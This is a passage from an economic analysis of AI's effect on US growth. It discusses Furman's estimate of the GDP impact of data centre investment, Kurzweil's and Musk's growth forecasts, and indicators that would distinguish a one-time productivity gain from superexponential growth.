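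Spending on AI has raised GDP more clearly, though not by much. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre investment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. The extra investment reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but imports made up about three quarters of it, so it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the boom in share prices, which makes people spend more, raises the effect to 0.6%. Furman leaves productivity gains out of these figures and describes the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large".

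This extra demand affects the level of output much more than its long-run growth. Furman expects data centre investment to reach 1.6% of GDP above trend by the end of 2026. If it stays there, its effect on GDP levels off at about 0.45% by the end of 2028. Spending on AI therefore has to keep rising as a share of GDP to keep adding to growth, whereas productivity gains could continue after the construction boom ends.

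These findings are consistent with the investment estimate, because even a large boom in a sector that makes up 3% of the economy has a small effect on the total. They show that the companies are investing in expectation of gains that have not yet appeared.

### Kurzweil's forecasts

People have predicted an economic acceleration from computing before. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, examines a 2001 essay by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil argued that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year, then widely seen as its limit, and that long-run growth would be "double exponential". Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

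In a 2024 book, Kurzweil argued that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital products. A smartphone counts for a few hundred dollars in GDP, although it is far more powerful than a computer that cost $3.1 million in 1963. He cites a calculation, based on the time Americans spent on social media, that they got more than $1 trillion a year in value from it around 2019.

Even if that figure is right, it is only about 5% of US GDP. Adding it all between 2005 and 2019 would raise growth by about 0.3 points a year, which is not enough to bring average growth of around 2% up to 3.5%. Other free products would add more, but the amount they add would have to rise each year to make growth accelerate. Kurzweil's explanation also makes the original forecast very hard to test with output data, since any missing growth could be in products that GDP doesn't count.

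More recent forecasts are easier to check. Around the start of 2026, Elon Musk predicted double-digit US growth within 12 to 18 months. FAI fitted a simple time-series model to quarterly growth since late 2020 and found that even one quarter at a 10% annual rate would fall well outside the model's 99% prediction range, though a quarter at 5% would not. Such a 10% quarter would be strong evidence that something had changed, but a rapid recovery from a recession could also produce one.

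### Telling acceleration from a one-time gain

A one-time gain can make growth rise for years. Suppose AI eventually makes the economy 30% more productive, and its adoption follows an S-curve that takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90%. AI adds about 0.5 percentage points to annual growth at the start of that period, 1.4 points after ten years and 0.5 points at the end. An analyst who looked only at the first decade would see growth speeding up. The table shows how each indicator should eventually behave if the gain happens once and if growth is superexponential.

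| Indicator | One-time gain | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| Output, TFP and labour productivity | Growth rises during adoption, then returns to its old rate | Growth keeps rising after adoption is complete |
| Capital's share of income | Settles at a new level | Keeps rising towards 100% |
| Network-adjusted capital share | Stops well below 100% | Approaches 100% in the industries that make machines |
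| Information capital's share of all capital | Settles at a new level | Keeps rising |
| Real interest rates | Rates for distant years hardly change | Rates for distant years rise more than near ones |
| AI investment | Falls back towards replacement | Keeps outgrowing GDP while earning a normal return |
| Energy and electricity use | Reaches a higher level, then grows normally | Growth keeps rising unless efficiency improves as fast |

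The interest-rate comparison needs bonds of several maturities, but Stanford tracks only the ten-year rate. The rows for capital and investment describe the kind of acceleration in Nordhaus's model. If AI instead sped up growth mainly through better discoveries, productivity growth could rise before capital's share changed much.

Capital's share could also reach 100% without superexponential growth. Stanford points out that if machines could do all the work but technology stopped improving, the economy would grow at a constant rate. If the number of such machines doubled every five years, output would grow by about 15% a year, far faster than today but still exponentially.
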